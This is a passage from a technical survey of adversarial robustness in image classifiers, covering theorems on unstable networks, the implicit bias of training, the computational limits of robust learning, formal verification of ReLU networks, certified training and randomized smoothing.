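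This does not contradict the distribution-free guarantees for robust learning, because the theorem fixes the network first and then chooses a distribution on which it fails. A robust PAC learner chooses its network after seeing a sample from the distribution, so on the new data it would see label-1 inputs at ±0.625 and could choose a different network.

Suppose the learner considers only cubes centred on the origin and applies RERM with ρ = 0.05. If the sample contains a label-1 input, the boundary must be beyond 0.675, because any closer boundary would allow a robust error on that input. The cubes are nested, so the class has VC dimension d = 1. For m = 1,000, Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound of 60d/(m + 1) limits the expected robust risk of their vote to about 0.06 on every distribution for which some cube has zero robust risk. Both the original and shifted data satisfy this condition.

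A remaining part of the theorem concerns unstable inputs that are so rare that the sample probably contains none of them.

### What random noise would reveal

The first network's instability does not show up on unaltered inputs, but a single test on perturbed inputs would reveal it. If a developer adds one small random perturbation to each of 1,000 inputs from D, the network will misclassify about 469 of them.

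Real networks usually behave very differently. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments by largely the same group that proved the cube theorem. They trained separate networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. The median accuracy on test images was 95.80%, and an attack changed the output on 89.96% of them. For each vulnerable image, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the successful attack. When the radius was twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 changed the output for 0.17% of these images. The figure was 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times.

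The explanation lies in the geometry of high dimensions. Suppose that the boundary near an input is flat and at a distance a, and that random perturbations come from a ball of radius b. Sutton and colleagues proved that such a perturbation crosses the boundary with probability at most

½(1 − a²/b²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 and b = 5a, the formula gives about 3 × 10^(−28). An attacker moves straight towards the boundary, while a random perturbation spreads its length over thousands of directions and so moves very little towards the boundary. The measured rates are far higher than the formula predicts, so the boundaries of real networks are probably not flat at this scale, or the attack did not always find the shortest route. Even at the measured rates, random perturbations are a very poor test for adversarial examples.

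The cube network fails the random test for two reasons. The first is that its label-1 inputs lie exactly on the boundary. Sutton and colleagues studied the effect of having no margin, using data from two half-balls, one for each label, whose flat faces are parallel. If there is a gap between the faces, the probability that random noise changes the output tends to zero as n grows. If the faces touch, the probability does not tend to zero, and for noise with the same radius as the half-balls, their lower bound on it is about 12% in the limit of large n. They conclude that a gap between typical inputs and the boundary keeps random tests from detecting the vulnerability.

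The second reason is that the input lies at a corner of the boundary. If the boundary were flat there, a small random perturbation would change the output about half the time. At a vertex of the cube, only one of the 2^n combinations of signs leads back into the cube, so the output almost always changes. The theorem's high probability of failure therefore depends on a boundary shape chosen to produce it, and nothing in the experiments suggests that boundaries around ordinary images have this shape.

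Adding noise during training would expose the cube network's instability, but it does little to protect real networks. In further CIFAR-10 experiments, Sutton and colleagues found that even large random perturbations did little to reduce the success of attacks and considerably lowered accuracy.

### Which network training finds

The theorem proves that an unstable minimiser exists, but not that training would find it. There is reason to doubt that ordinary training would, because it usually minimises a smooth loss that depends on the score, whereas the theorem's loss compares only final labels.

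A common choice is the logistic loss, which equals ln(1 + e^(−y·score)) on an example with label y, where labels are +1 or −1 and a positive score predicts +1. An input exactly on the boundary has a score of 0, so its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The first cube network would have this loss on every label-1 example. If training brings the loss close to zero on every example, then no training input is exactly on the boundary.

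It can still end with one very close to the boundary. For example, with the score 0.001κ − s(x) and κ = 10,000, every vertex has a score of 10 and a logistic loss below 0.00005, but the boundary is only about 0.001 away. A random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.1 still changes the output about 93% of the time. Exact contact with the boundary is needed only for the theorem's claim about arbitrarily small perturbations.

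Preferring small weights helps here because the loss now depends on the score. If every training example must have a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the boundary at 0.001 requires κ = 1,000. The redesigned network, with a score of 0.125κ, needs only κ = 8. Among these networks, the one that achieves the required scores with the smallest weights has a comfortable margin.

Gradient training has a tendency of this kind even without a weight penalty. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on homogeneous networks with the logistic or the exponential loss. They proved that once the loss is low enough for every training example to be classified correctly, the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

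minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i·Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Here θ contains all the parameters, and Φ(θ; x) is the network's score at x. For a linear classifier, solving this problem places the boundary as far as possible from the training inputs. One might naturally expect the same of a neural network.

Vardi and colleagues proved that this expectation can fail. They considered two-layer ReLU networks and training inputs of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network for such data exists, with one hidden unit for each training example that is active only near that example. An adversary needs a perturbation of length proportional to √n to change this network's output. But if the number of examples is proportional to n and the inputs are close enough to perpendicular, every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, of any width, can be changed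 at every training example by a perturbation whose length stays bounded as n grows. The same vector works for all the examples, with its sign reversed for one of the two labels, and it depends only on the training data.

That theorem limits the number of training examples to roughly the input dimension and measures robustness only on those examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The training set needs only as many examples as there are clusters, up to logarithmic factors, and can be much larger. Gradient flow that reaches a low training loss then converges to a network that has a small error on new inputs, but small perturbations of those inputs change its output. A much more robust two-layer network exists for the same data.

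Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, illustrate the problem with data that form K tight clusters. The cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each cluster has one of two labels. One classifier compares an input with the average direction of all the clusters that share a label. Another has a separate unit for each cluster. Both are very accurate on unaltered inputs.

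At a cluster centre with the positive label, the averaging classifier has a score of 1. Moving the input a distance r away from all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones changes each cluster's contribution slightly, and these changes together reduce the score to 1 − r√K, where K is the number of clusters. The predicted label therefore changes at r = 1/√K, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. The classifier with separate units withstands perturbations up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres, for any K. Min and Vidal conjecture, with support from experiments, that gradient flow on ordinary ReLU networks finds the averaging classifier if the initial weights are small.

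These results give the cube theorem some of the support it lacks on its own. In the settings they cover, training tends towards the unstable network without anyone choosing it deliberately. They also describe a more realistic kind of instability, in which a perturbation in one particular direction changes the label. However, they assume two-layer networks, an idealised training process and nearly perpendicular examples or cluster centres. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that their perturbation also changes almost all the labels when the training set is much larger than the input dimension.

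The architecture can affect whether a network is robust. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version that reduces a unit's response more when the input and the unit's weights point in different directions. They proved that the resulting classifier with separate units is robust, and conjectured that gradient flow finds it. Their shallow networks with the new units were much more robust on real datasets. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, credit Min and Vidal with a proof that gradient flow finds robust solutions with such units on clustered data.

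Even when training tends towards the most robust network, it may approach it slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient descent on a network with two ReLU units and two training inputs, −1 with the negative label and 1 with the positive one. The best boundary is at 0, which leaves a margin of 1 on each side. After an initial phase, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ their constants. The numerator approaches a number that depends on the initial parameters and is almost never exactly zero. The denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of training steps. The distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, and halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

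Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow. They prove it only for the two-unit network, but think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster. A network that converges this slowly can still be robust. If the numerator approaches 1, the boundary is within roughly 0.1 of the best position after a million steps, which already leaves a margin of about 0.9.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a robust loss. This loss uses the worst perturbation of each training example, and gradient descent on it tends towards the direction with the largest robust margin. An earlier proof required the step size to shrink exponentially with the square root of the input dimension, but the new analysis allows much larger steps. The worst perturbation has an exact formula for a linear classifier, so the training procedure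 can compute the robust loss. For a deep network, training can usually only estimate this loss, using an attack. An earlier theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić addresses the more basic problem of whether any algorithm can compute a stable network from the data.

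## Finding a stable network when one exists

Training can miss a stable network for several reasons. An unstable network may have the same training loss, or the architecture may be too small for a stable one. Some networks provably exist although no algorithm can compute them, even with unlimited time. Finally, a robust loss may favour the stable network but take too long to minimise, which is the only one of these problems that faster computers can help with.

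### Labels in ever narrower strips

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) constructs a family of problems in which each input consists of two or more numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends only on the first, x₁. In a typical case, the label is 0 when x₁ is between 1/2 and 1, changes to 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, returns to 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and keeps alternating in narrower and narrower strips as x₁ approaches 0.

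Each strip contains exactly one point that the distribution D can produce. The kth point has x₁ = 1/(k + ½), which gives 2/3, 2/5, 2/7 and so on. Its second coordinate, x₂, is 0 if the label is 0 and a tiny amount τ if the label is 1. Any other coordinates are 0. Points 2j − 1 and 2j each have probability proportional to j^(−3/2), so points in narrow strips are rare, but a large sample still contains many of them.

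A network can use x₂ alone to compute the score x₂/τ, which equals the label. One unit per layer is enough, so every architecture contains such a network. It makes no errors on any sample and minimises every loss that is zero exactly when the outputs equal the labels. But the cue in x₂ is fragile, because subtracting τ removes it without changing the correct label.

The theorem concerns a fixed architecture and a sample large enough for it. With high probability, every network of that architecture, however it was trained, mislabels some of the training or test inputs after a tiny perturbation. The perturbation can have any size above zero, provided τ is small enough for that size. The same perturbation, which changes at most two of an input's numbers, causes all of these errors. A larger network exists that classifies the whole sample correctly and withstands such perturbations. In the cube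 construction, the stable and unstable networks have the same architecture, whereas here no choice of weights makes the fixed architecture stable.

Once the cue is gone, the network must follow the alternating labels using x₁ alone. As x₁ varies, the score of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of N units has at most N + 1 straight pieces. With more hidden layers, the limit is the product (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…, with one factor per layer. The score crosses the decision threshold at most once on each piece, so if a piece spans many strips, the network mislabels about half of them.

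The stable network ignores x₂. For each label-1 point, it combines four ReLU units into a plateau of height 1 over that point, and its score is 0 at the label-0 points. Larger samples contain points from narrower strips, so the number of units must grow with the sample. The network is also stable only to smaller changes in x₁, since no classifier can be stable to changes larger than the width of a strip.

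### What adversarial training gains on the strips

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that training with a fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, and that adversarial training lowers performance if it increases stability. But in their example, the loss of accuracy can be small.

Let τ and the adversary's radius ρ both be one millionth. A single hidden layer of 1,000 units is enough for plateaus over the first 250 label-1 points. If the network outputs 0 at all other points, it errs only on the later label-1 points, whose total probability is about 0.024. Changing each number by up to a millionth adds no errors, so the robust risk is also about 0.024.

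The network that relies on the cue has an ordinary risk of 0 and a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can add or remove the cue. Given enough examples, RERM, the ideal form of adversarial training, would instead select a network about as good as the one with plateaus, or better. The plateau network still counts as a failure under the theorem, because a large enough sample contains some rare inputs that it mislabels.

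For q unstable inputs, the theorem also requires at least C·[q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2) training and test examples, where the conditions in the proof make C about 4 million. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units would need about 125 billion examples for a single unstable input, and each further layer of that width multiplies the number by roughly 32,000. A sharper proof might reduce C considerably, but image networks are usually large relative to their data, as the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues was.

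The theorem therefore rules out a single architecture that stays accurate and stable as the data grow without limit, but a given data set may still have a stable network of practical size.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find

Finding a robust network may be computationally infeasible even if the architecture contains one and the sample is large enough to identify it. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) proves this under the assumption that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no algorithm can invert it in time polynomial in the length of the input. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

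Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom function F with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute F(x) quickly, but no efficient algorithm without it can distinguish the values of F from coin flips, even after seeing many of them.

Each input is built from a random string x. If the label is 0, the input encodes the pair (x, F(x)), and if the label is 1, it encodes (x, 1 − F(x)). The encoding uses an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the pair even when an eighth of the bits are wrong. The label itself goes in front as an extra bit.

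Unaltered inputs are easy to classify because the first bit is the label. A robust classifier that has the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, computes F(x) and compares. With a codeword of 8,000 bits, it withstands 1,000 flipped bits. It is also fast, and a neural network of polynomial size can do the same computation.

The adversary needs to change only one bit. If it always sets the first bit to 0, the learner has to predict F(x) for a new x, and no efficient learner, proper or improper, can do this noticeably better than chance. Efficient adversarial training therefore doesn't help, since a network trained to ignore the first bit would still have to predict F(x).

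This task needs few examples but an infeasible amount of computation. A 256-bit key gives 2^256 candidate classifiers, and by the bound for finite classes, which also holds for the robust loss, about 3,640 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But trying the keys one by one could take about 10^77 attempts. In the bagging theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri, each run of RERM counts as a single step, but here even one run is infeasible.

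The task is artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues point out that its hardness comes from F, not from the perturbations. They therefore give a second task in which the unaltered data are easy to learn. Inputs with label 0 are codewords of a random linear code, meaning they satisfy a system of linear equations modulo 2. Inputs with label 1 are codewords with every bit flipped. Given enough examples, a learner can work out the code by Gaussian elimination, then classify unaltered inputs and generate new ones.

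The adversary in this task flips about √n random bits of an n-bit input. An efficient robust classifier exists because the code has hidden equations, each involving a small, odd number of bits. Flipping a few bits of a codeword violates only a minority of these equations, whereas flipping all the bits violates every one. Learning a robust classifier from examples is as hard as learning parity with noise. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard, but that is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

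### Statistical queries and natural tasks

Degwekar and colleagues build on two papers from 2018. They report that in the first, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn give a task for which a moderate number of examples contains enough information for robust learning, but every statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries. Such an algorithm has no access to individual examples and receives only approximate averages over D, such as the share of inputs with a certain property.

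This bound does not depend on cryptography, and it is relevant to gradient training, which works with averages over examples, as statistical-query algorithms do. But it does not cover some efficient methods, such as Gaussian elimination, which uses individual examples to learn parity functions that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn quickly.

The second paper, written with Lee, covers all efficient algorithms, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. Its robust classifier tries every combination of flipped bits, so it is efficient only if the number of flips stays constant as the input grows. With 10 flips among 1,000 bits, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations. The error-correcting code in the later work removes this limitation.

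Photographs seem unlikely to be hard in the same way, given a converse that Degwekar and colleagues prove. Suppose that a robust classifier exists, and that one efficient adversary can perturb inputs so that no efficient learner classifies more than 60% of them correctly. The robust classifier separates the perturbed inputs with label 0 from those with label 1, so the two distributions are very different, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. Such a pair of distributions is enough to build a one-way function.

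Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification gave rise to cryptography. A possible optimistic interpretation, they suggest, is that every natural task with a robust classifier also has an efficient way to find one, but nobody has discovered it yet.

The converse requires an adversary that can defeat every efficient learner with the same method. Real attackers usually search for a weakness in one particular network. If each classifier only has its own efficient attack, Degwekar and colleagues do not know how to derive a one-way function. Robust learning of natural images could therefore be hard in this weaker sense without any consequence for cryptography.

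### Computing from approximate data

The remaining obstacle would persist on an infinitely fast computer. A computer cannot store a number such as 1/3 exactly in binary, and its arithmetic introduces rounding errors, which often have the same effect as a small change in the input. Bastounis and colleagues therefore use a model in which the algorithm receives only approximations of the training inputs. It can request every number to within 2^(−k), for any k and as many times as needed, but it must stop after finitely many requests, and its answer must be correct for every valid sequence of approximations.

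The second theorem considers an algorithm that only has to compute the outputs, on the training inputs, of some network whose training loss is close to the minimum. Such a network always exists. But for any architecture and any randomised algorithm, there are training sets on which the answer is wrong by nearly 1/4, on a scale where the labels are 0 and 1, with a probability as close to 1/2 as desired.

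The points in the strips show how this can happen. Suppose an algorithm has computed with 100 binary digits of every number and obtained x₂ = 0 each time. The cue τ may be zero, or it may be positive but smaller than 2^(−100). If it is positive, some network of the architecture reproduces every label by using x₂. If it is zero, no network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units can fit 3,003 alternating labels, and each such network is off by at least 1/2 on some input. The correct answers in the two cases are about 1/2 apart, so any single answer is off by at least about 1/4 in one of them. The same problem arises with more digits, because τ may be smaller still.

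This theorem is about networks with low training loss, which need not be stable. In the strip example, the algorithm cannot compute the network that relies on the fragile cue. The plateau network is easier to compute, because its score is constant around each training point. Approximations good enough to separate the strips are sufficient for writing down suitable weights. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether stable networks like this one are near-minimisers of some robust loss and, if so, whether algorithms can compute them efficiently.

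The practical relevance is also limited because pixel values in an ordinary image file are exact whole numbers. Rounding during training can still create ambiguity, but a developer rarely needs the outputs of a near-perfect minimiser, since a network with a moderately low loss may be good enough.

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen studied similar limits for inverse problems, in which a network reconstructs an image from incomplete measurements, such as those from an MRI scanner. Researchers studying such limits often find that algorithms can reach any accuracy up to a threshold, but that computing a more accurate solution is infeasible or impossible, even though one exists. Colbrook and colleagues concluded that algorithms can compute only a small subset of the networks that theorems show to exist. They also proved that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks under specific assumptions.

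Approximate data cause the same problem for interval neural networks, which estimate the uncertainty of a reconstruction. An interval neural network is a pair of networks that give a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. Ideally, the intervals are as narrow as possible while still containing every training image with the same measurement.

Suppose the measurement is the sum of two pixels. The images (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) have the same sum, so the best interval for each pixel runs from 0.2 to 0.4. If the second sum is larger by 10^(−30), the measurements differ and the best intervals have width zero. An algorithm may have to stop before it can tell these cases apart, and it may then report intervals that are too narrow or too wide. For images scaled to length at most 1, the unavoidable error can be almost 1/16, even if the algorithm receives a perfectly trained reconstruction network.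 The failure depends on training images whose measurements are equal or nearly equal.

### Robust learning by a program

*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies a limit that comes from computability rather than rounding. In computable PAC learning, the learner must be a program that always halts and outputs a classifier that a computer can run. The PAC theorems in earlier sections allow any mathematical rule as a learner, even one that no program can carry out.

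They prove that a class can be computably learnable in the ordinary sense, and robustly learnable by some mathematical rule, even though no program learns it robustly. They define a computable robust shattering dimension and show that a finite value is necessary but not sufficient for a program to learn a class robustly.

This obstacle disappears on an actual computer if the weights and pixels have a fixed number of bits. A program can then, in principle, try every network of the architecture on every allowed version of every training image. This search is an exact form of RERM, and the remaining obstacle is the time it takes.

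Gourdeau and colleagues also found that a program can sometimes learn robustly even when no program can compute the robust loss. In the trivial case of a class with only one classifier, the learner outputs that classifier without looking at the data, even if no program can decide whether it makes an error somewhere in an infinite set U(x).

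## Verifying one network at one input

If each pixel may change only by a limited amount, a program can in principle always decide whether a ReLU network's output is constant throughout U(x). The network consists of finitely many linear pieces, which the program can examine one by one, but there can be too many pieces for this to be practical.

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an input x and a radius ρ. It returns a certificate, a counterexample (a point z in U(x) with a different label) or "unknown". Most verifiers work with the margin, which is the score of the network's label for x minus the highest score of any other label. They try to prove that the lowest margin in U(x) is above zero, which means the label cannot change there.

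A verifier is sound if every certificate it issues is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a certificate or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for an input at which the network is stable.

### Interval bounds and why they fail

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the difficulty. Let its margin be

f(x) = 0.5 + relu(x) − relu(x − 0.1), for x from −1 to 1,

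where relu(s) = max(0, s). The margin is 0.5 for negative x, rises to 0.6 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, and stays there. Its minimum is 0.5, so the label never changes.

The simplest sound method, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. Here relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, and relu(x − 0.1) lies between 0 and 0.9. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true. The bound is too low because it combines the first unit's lowest value, which occurs when x is at most 0, with the second unit's highest value, which occurs only at x = 1.

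*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) explains where the imprecision comes from. A ReLU unit is stable if its input keeps the same sign throughout the region, so that it either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs zero. If the input can have either sign, the unit is unstable and the verifier must allow for both cases. Both units in the example are unstable. In a deep network the resulting imprecision grows from layer to layer, often until the final bounds are too loose to prove anything.

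### Tighter relaxations

A relaxation replaces the set of the network's exact behaviours with a larger set that is easier to search. The method is sound because the larger set contains every real behaviour, so the minimum over it cannot be above the true minimum.

Intervals discard the relation between a unit's input and its output. A common alternative, which Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, keeps part of it. If an unstable unit's input s lies between l and u, its output t satisfies

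t ≥ 0, t ≥ s and t ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These three conditions describe a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. They are all linear, so a linear program can find the lowest margin they allow.

In the example, the second unit's input lies between −1.1 and 0.9, so its output is at most 0.45(x + 1). The margin is therefore at least 0.5 + max(0, x) − 0.45(x + 1). This lower bound is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 0.05. That is a tenth of the true minimum, but it is positive, so the verifier can issue a certificate.

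Semidefinite relaxations also restrict how the values of different units can vary together. They usually give tighter bounds but require much more computation. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on MNIST digits in which a semidefinite verifier certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. When a faster linear verifier ran first and the semidefinite one ran only on the remaining inputs, the two together certified 36% in 72 minutes.

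A tighter method should in theory certify every input that a looser one does, but the semidefinite solver failed to converge on some inputs, and the network's training suited one method better than the other. Combining the methods is safe because each input needs only one sound proof.

### Exact answers by branching

Branch and bound turns a relaxation into a complete method by splitting the problem at unstable units. In the example, splitting at the first unit gives two cases:

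- If x ≤ 0, both units output 0 and the margin is exactly 0.5.
- If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs x, and the triangle for the second limits its output to 0.9x. The margin is at least 0.5 + 0.1x, which is at least 0.5.

One split raised the bound from 0.05 to the true minimum. In general, the verifier keeps splitting every case whose bound is negative. Once it has fixed every unit in a case as on or off, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact minimum. The search ends when every case has a positive bound or when the verifier finds an input with a negative margin.

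With s unstable units, a network can have up to 2^s on/off patterns, or about 10^15 for 50 units. Some patterns are impossible. In the example, the first unit cannot be off while the second is on, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.1. Good bounds also rule out many patterns early, and modern verifiers depend on this. But developers usually set a time limit, so even a complete verifier may return "unknown".

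The shape of U(x) also affects how much computation verification takes. A limit on every pixel gives a single box. If the adversary may instead change any three of a digit's 784 pixels by any amount, there are about 80 million choices of pixels, each with its own box. Das and colleagues studied a shortcut for such families of problems, in which the verifier skips the remaining layers if the bounds at some layer lie inside bounds that have already led to a certificate. Their method for deciding where to use this shortcut was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method. The shortcut helps little when different boxes make different units unstable, because bounds wide enough to cover all the boxes are too loose to certify.

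### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, including thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows how a network can encode a logic problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all m clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLU units. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the four units together add 1/3 to the output if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

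The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, but Soltanalian proves that rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The highest output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. A verifier that decides whether the output always stays below m/3 also decides whether all the clauses can be true at once.

Soltanalian proves that adding a little random noise to the weights of such networks does not make them easy to verify, under the standard assumption that some NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithm. This matters because nobody trains networks of this kind, and they could have been hard only because their weights fit together so precisely. Noise does remove the bad cases of some algorithms, the best-known example being the simplex method for linear programs.

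The proof uses sets of clauses for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of about 0.017m on each side.

Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), about 0.0005, to every weight and constant changes the output by at most a quantity that averages only about 0.009m. The noise therefore leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average for every noisy network could solve the original logic problems. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

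This result concerns the worst network someone could choose before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Verification competitions give a better idea of practical difficulty. Soltanalian cites the report on the 2025 competition as evidence of continuing progress and of large differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

### Failed attacks and random tests

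Since proofs are expensive, developers often test a network by attacking it, even though a failed attack proves nothing.

Gokavarapu and colleagues give an example in which the network fails on a small fraction q of U(x) and is right everywhere else. The probability that N independent random points all miss the failures is (1 − q)^N. If q is one in a billion and N is one million, this probability is 99.9%. A gradient attack, which follows the slope of the network's score, would do no better if the score were flat outside the failure region.

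In real networks, attacks often succeed on inputs where random perturbations don't change the label. Sutton and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, using photographs of clothing (Fashion MNIST), German traffic signs and ImageNet. The last two columns of the table give the share of vulnerable images whose label changed under at least one of 2,000 random perturbations, sampled from balls with radii of 5 and 10 times the attack's length.

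| Test images | Vulnerable to the attack | Random, 5 times the length | Random, 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.07% | almost none | 1.4% |

The ImageNet networks were the most vulnerable to attack and the least affected by noise. Each of their inputs has 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the theory of Sutton and colleagues predicts that random noise becomes less informative as the input size grows.

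Even when random perturbations can change a network's label for an image, they may do so very rarely. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) gives two examples, a photograph of an aeroplane and one of a cat. Of 2,000 large random perturbations, 4 changed the network's label for the aeroplane and 83 changed it for the cat. Adversarial attacks succeeded without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05 for the aeroplane or 0.19 for the cat, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tried only 100 of the random perturbations on the aeroplane would have had about an 82% chance of seeing no failure.

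If all 2,000 perturbations leave the label unchanged, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of such perturbations change it, but a certificate requires that none do.

### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Standard adversarial training does not produce networks that are easy to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used it to train a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, or two brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The network withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 72.41% of the test images. Yet α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

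Melis and colleagues record the certified accuracy as approximately zero, but ten images are too few to establish that. If they were a random sample, certifying none of them would be compatible with up to about 26% of images being certifiable. The network may also be robust at many inputs where nobody can prove it in reasonable time.

Certified training makes the proof easier by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst perturbation that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Interval training uses a loss computed from interval bounds, which cannot be lower than the true worst case but may be much higher. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, but usually reduces accuracy considerably.

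Experiments have repeatedly found that tighter relaxations work worse in training, although they work better in verification. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

The most successful recent methods mix the two kinds of loss:

(1 − w) × adversarial loss + w × interval loss,

with a small weight w. The method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, changes the adversarial part. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a student with the same architecture to give perturbed images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones.

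In tests with w between 0.0005 and 0.05, lowering w improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. Certified accuracy also improved at first, but dropped sharply once w became too small.

The mixed loss is not an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low mixed loss does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. The certificates remain sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

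### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A different approach uses the Lipschitz guarantee from the discussion of the cube networks. If the network has margin γ at x and Lipschitz constant at most L, then no perturbation of x shorter than γ/L changes its classification. Once L is known, computing this certificate takes only one evaluation of the network.

A good L is hard to find. Multiplying and adding the largest possible slopes of the layers gives a valid bound, but often a loose one. In the example f(x), each of the two hidden units has a slope of at most 1, so this method gives L = 2. At x = 0, where the margin is 0.5, it certifies changes of up to 0.25. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the margin rises with slope 1 between 0 and 0.1 and is flat elsewhere. Using it would double the certified radius to 0.5. Even this radius is too small, since the label does not change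 anywhere between −1 and 1.

Some architectures keep the constant small by design. In SortNet, which Melis and colleagues include in their comparison, changing every pixel by up to ρ changes each score by at most ρ. The winning label's score can fall by ρ while another rises by ρ, so a lead of more than 2ρ certifies the label. For ρ = 8/255, the lead must exceed about 0.063. SortNet does not use ReLU units, so this guarantee requires choosing a different architecture before training.

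### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can be used to turn a given network into a new classifier whose stability can be proved, but not to prove that the original network is stable. For any base classifier f and input x, the smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a tight analysis of this method in 2019.

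Suppose f gives the noisy input the label A with probability p > 1/2. An adversary moves x by a vector v of Euclidean length r, which also moves the centre of the noise by v. We want to know how far this can lower the probability of A.

The answer depends on where f outputs A. The ratio between the old and new noise densities at a point depends only on the point's position along v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about distinguishing two distributions, the worst case is therefore when f outputs A at exactly the points whose displacement from x in the direction of v is at most some number c. This region has a flat boundary perpendicular to v.

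Let Φ(s) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most s, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. The region must have probability p under the original noise, so Φ(c/σ) = p and c = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the move, the boundary is only c − r away from the new centre, and the probability of A is

Φ((c − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above 1/2 as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Every other region with the same p gives A at least this probability, so g keeps the label A for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

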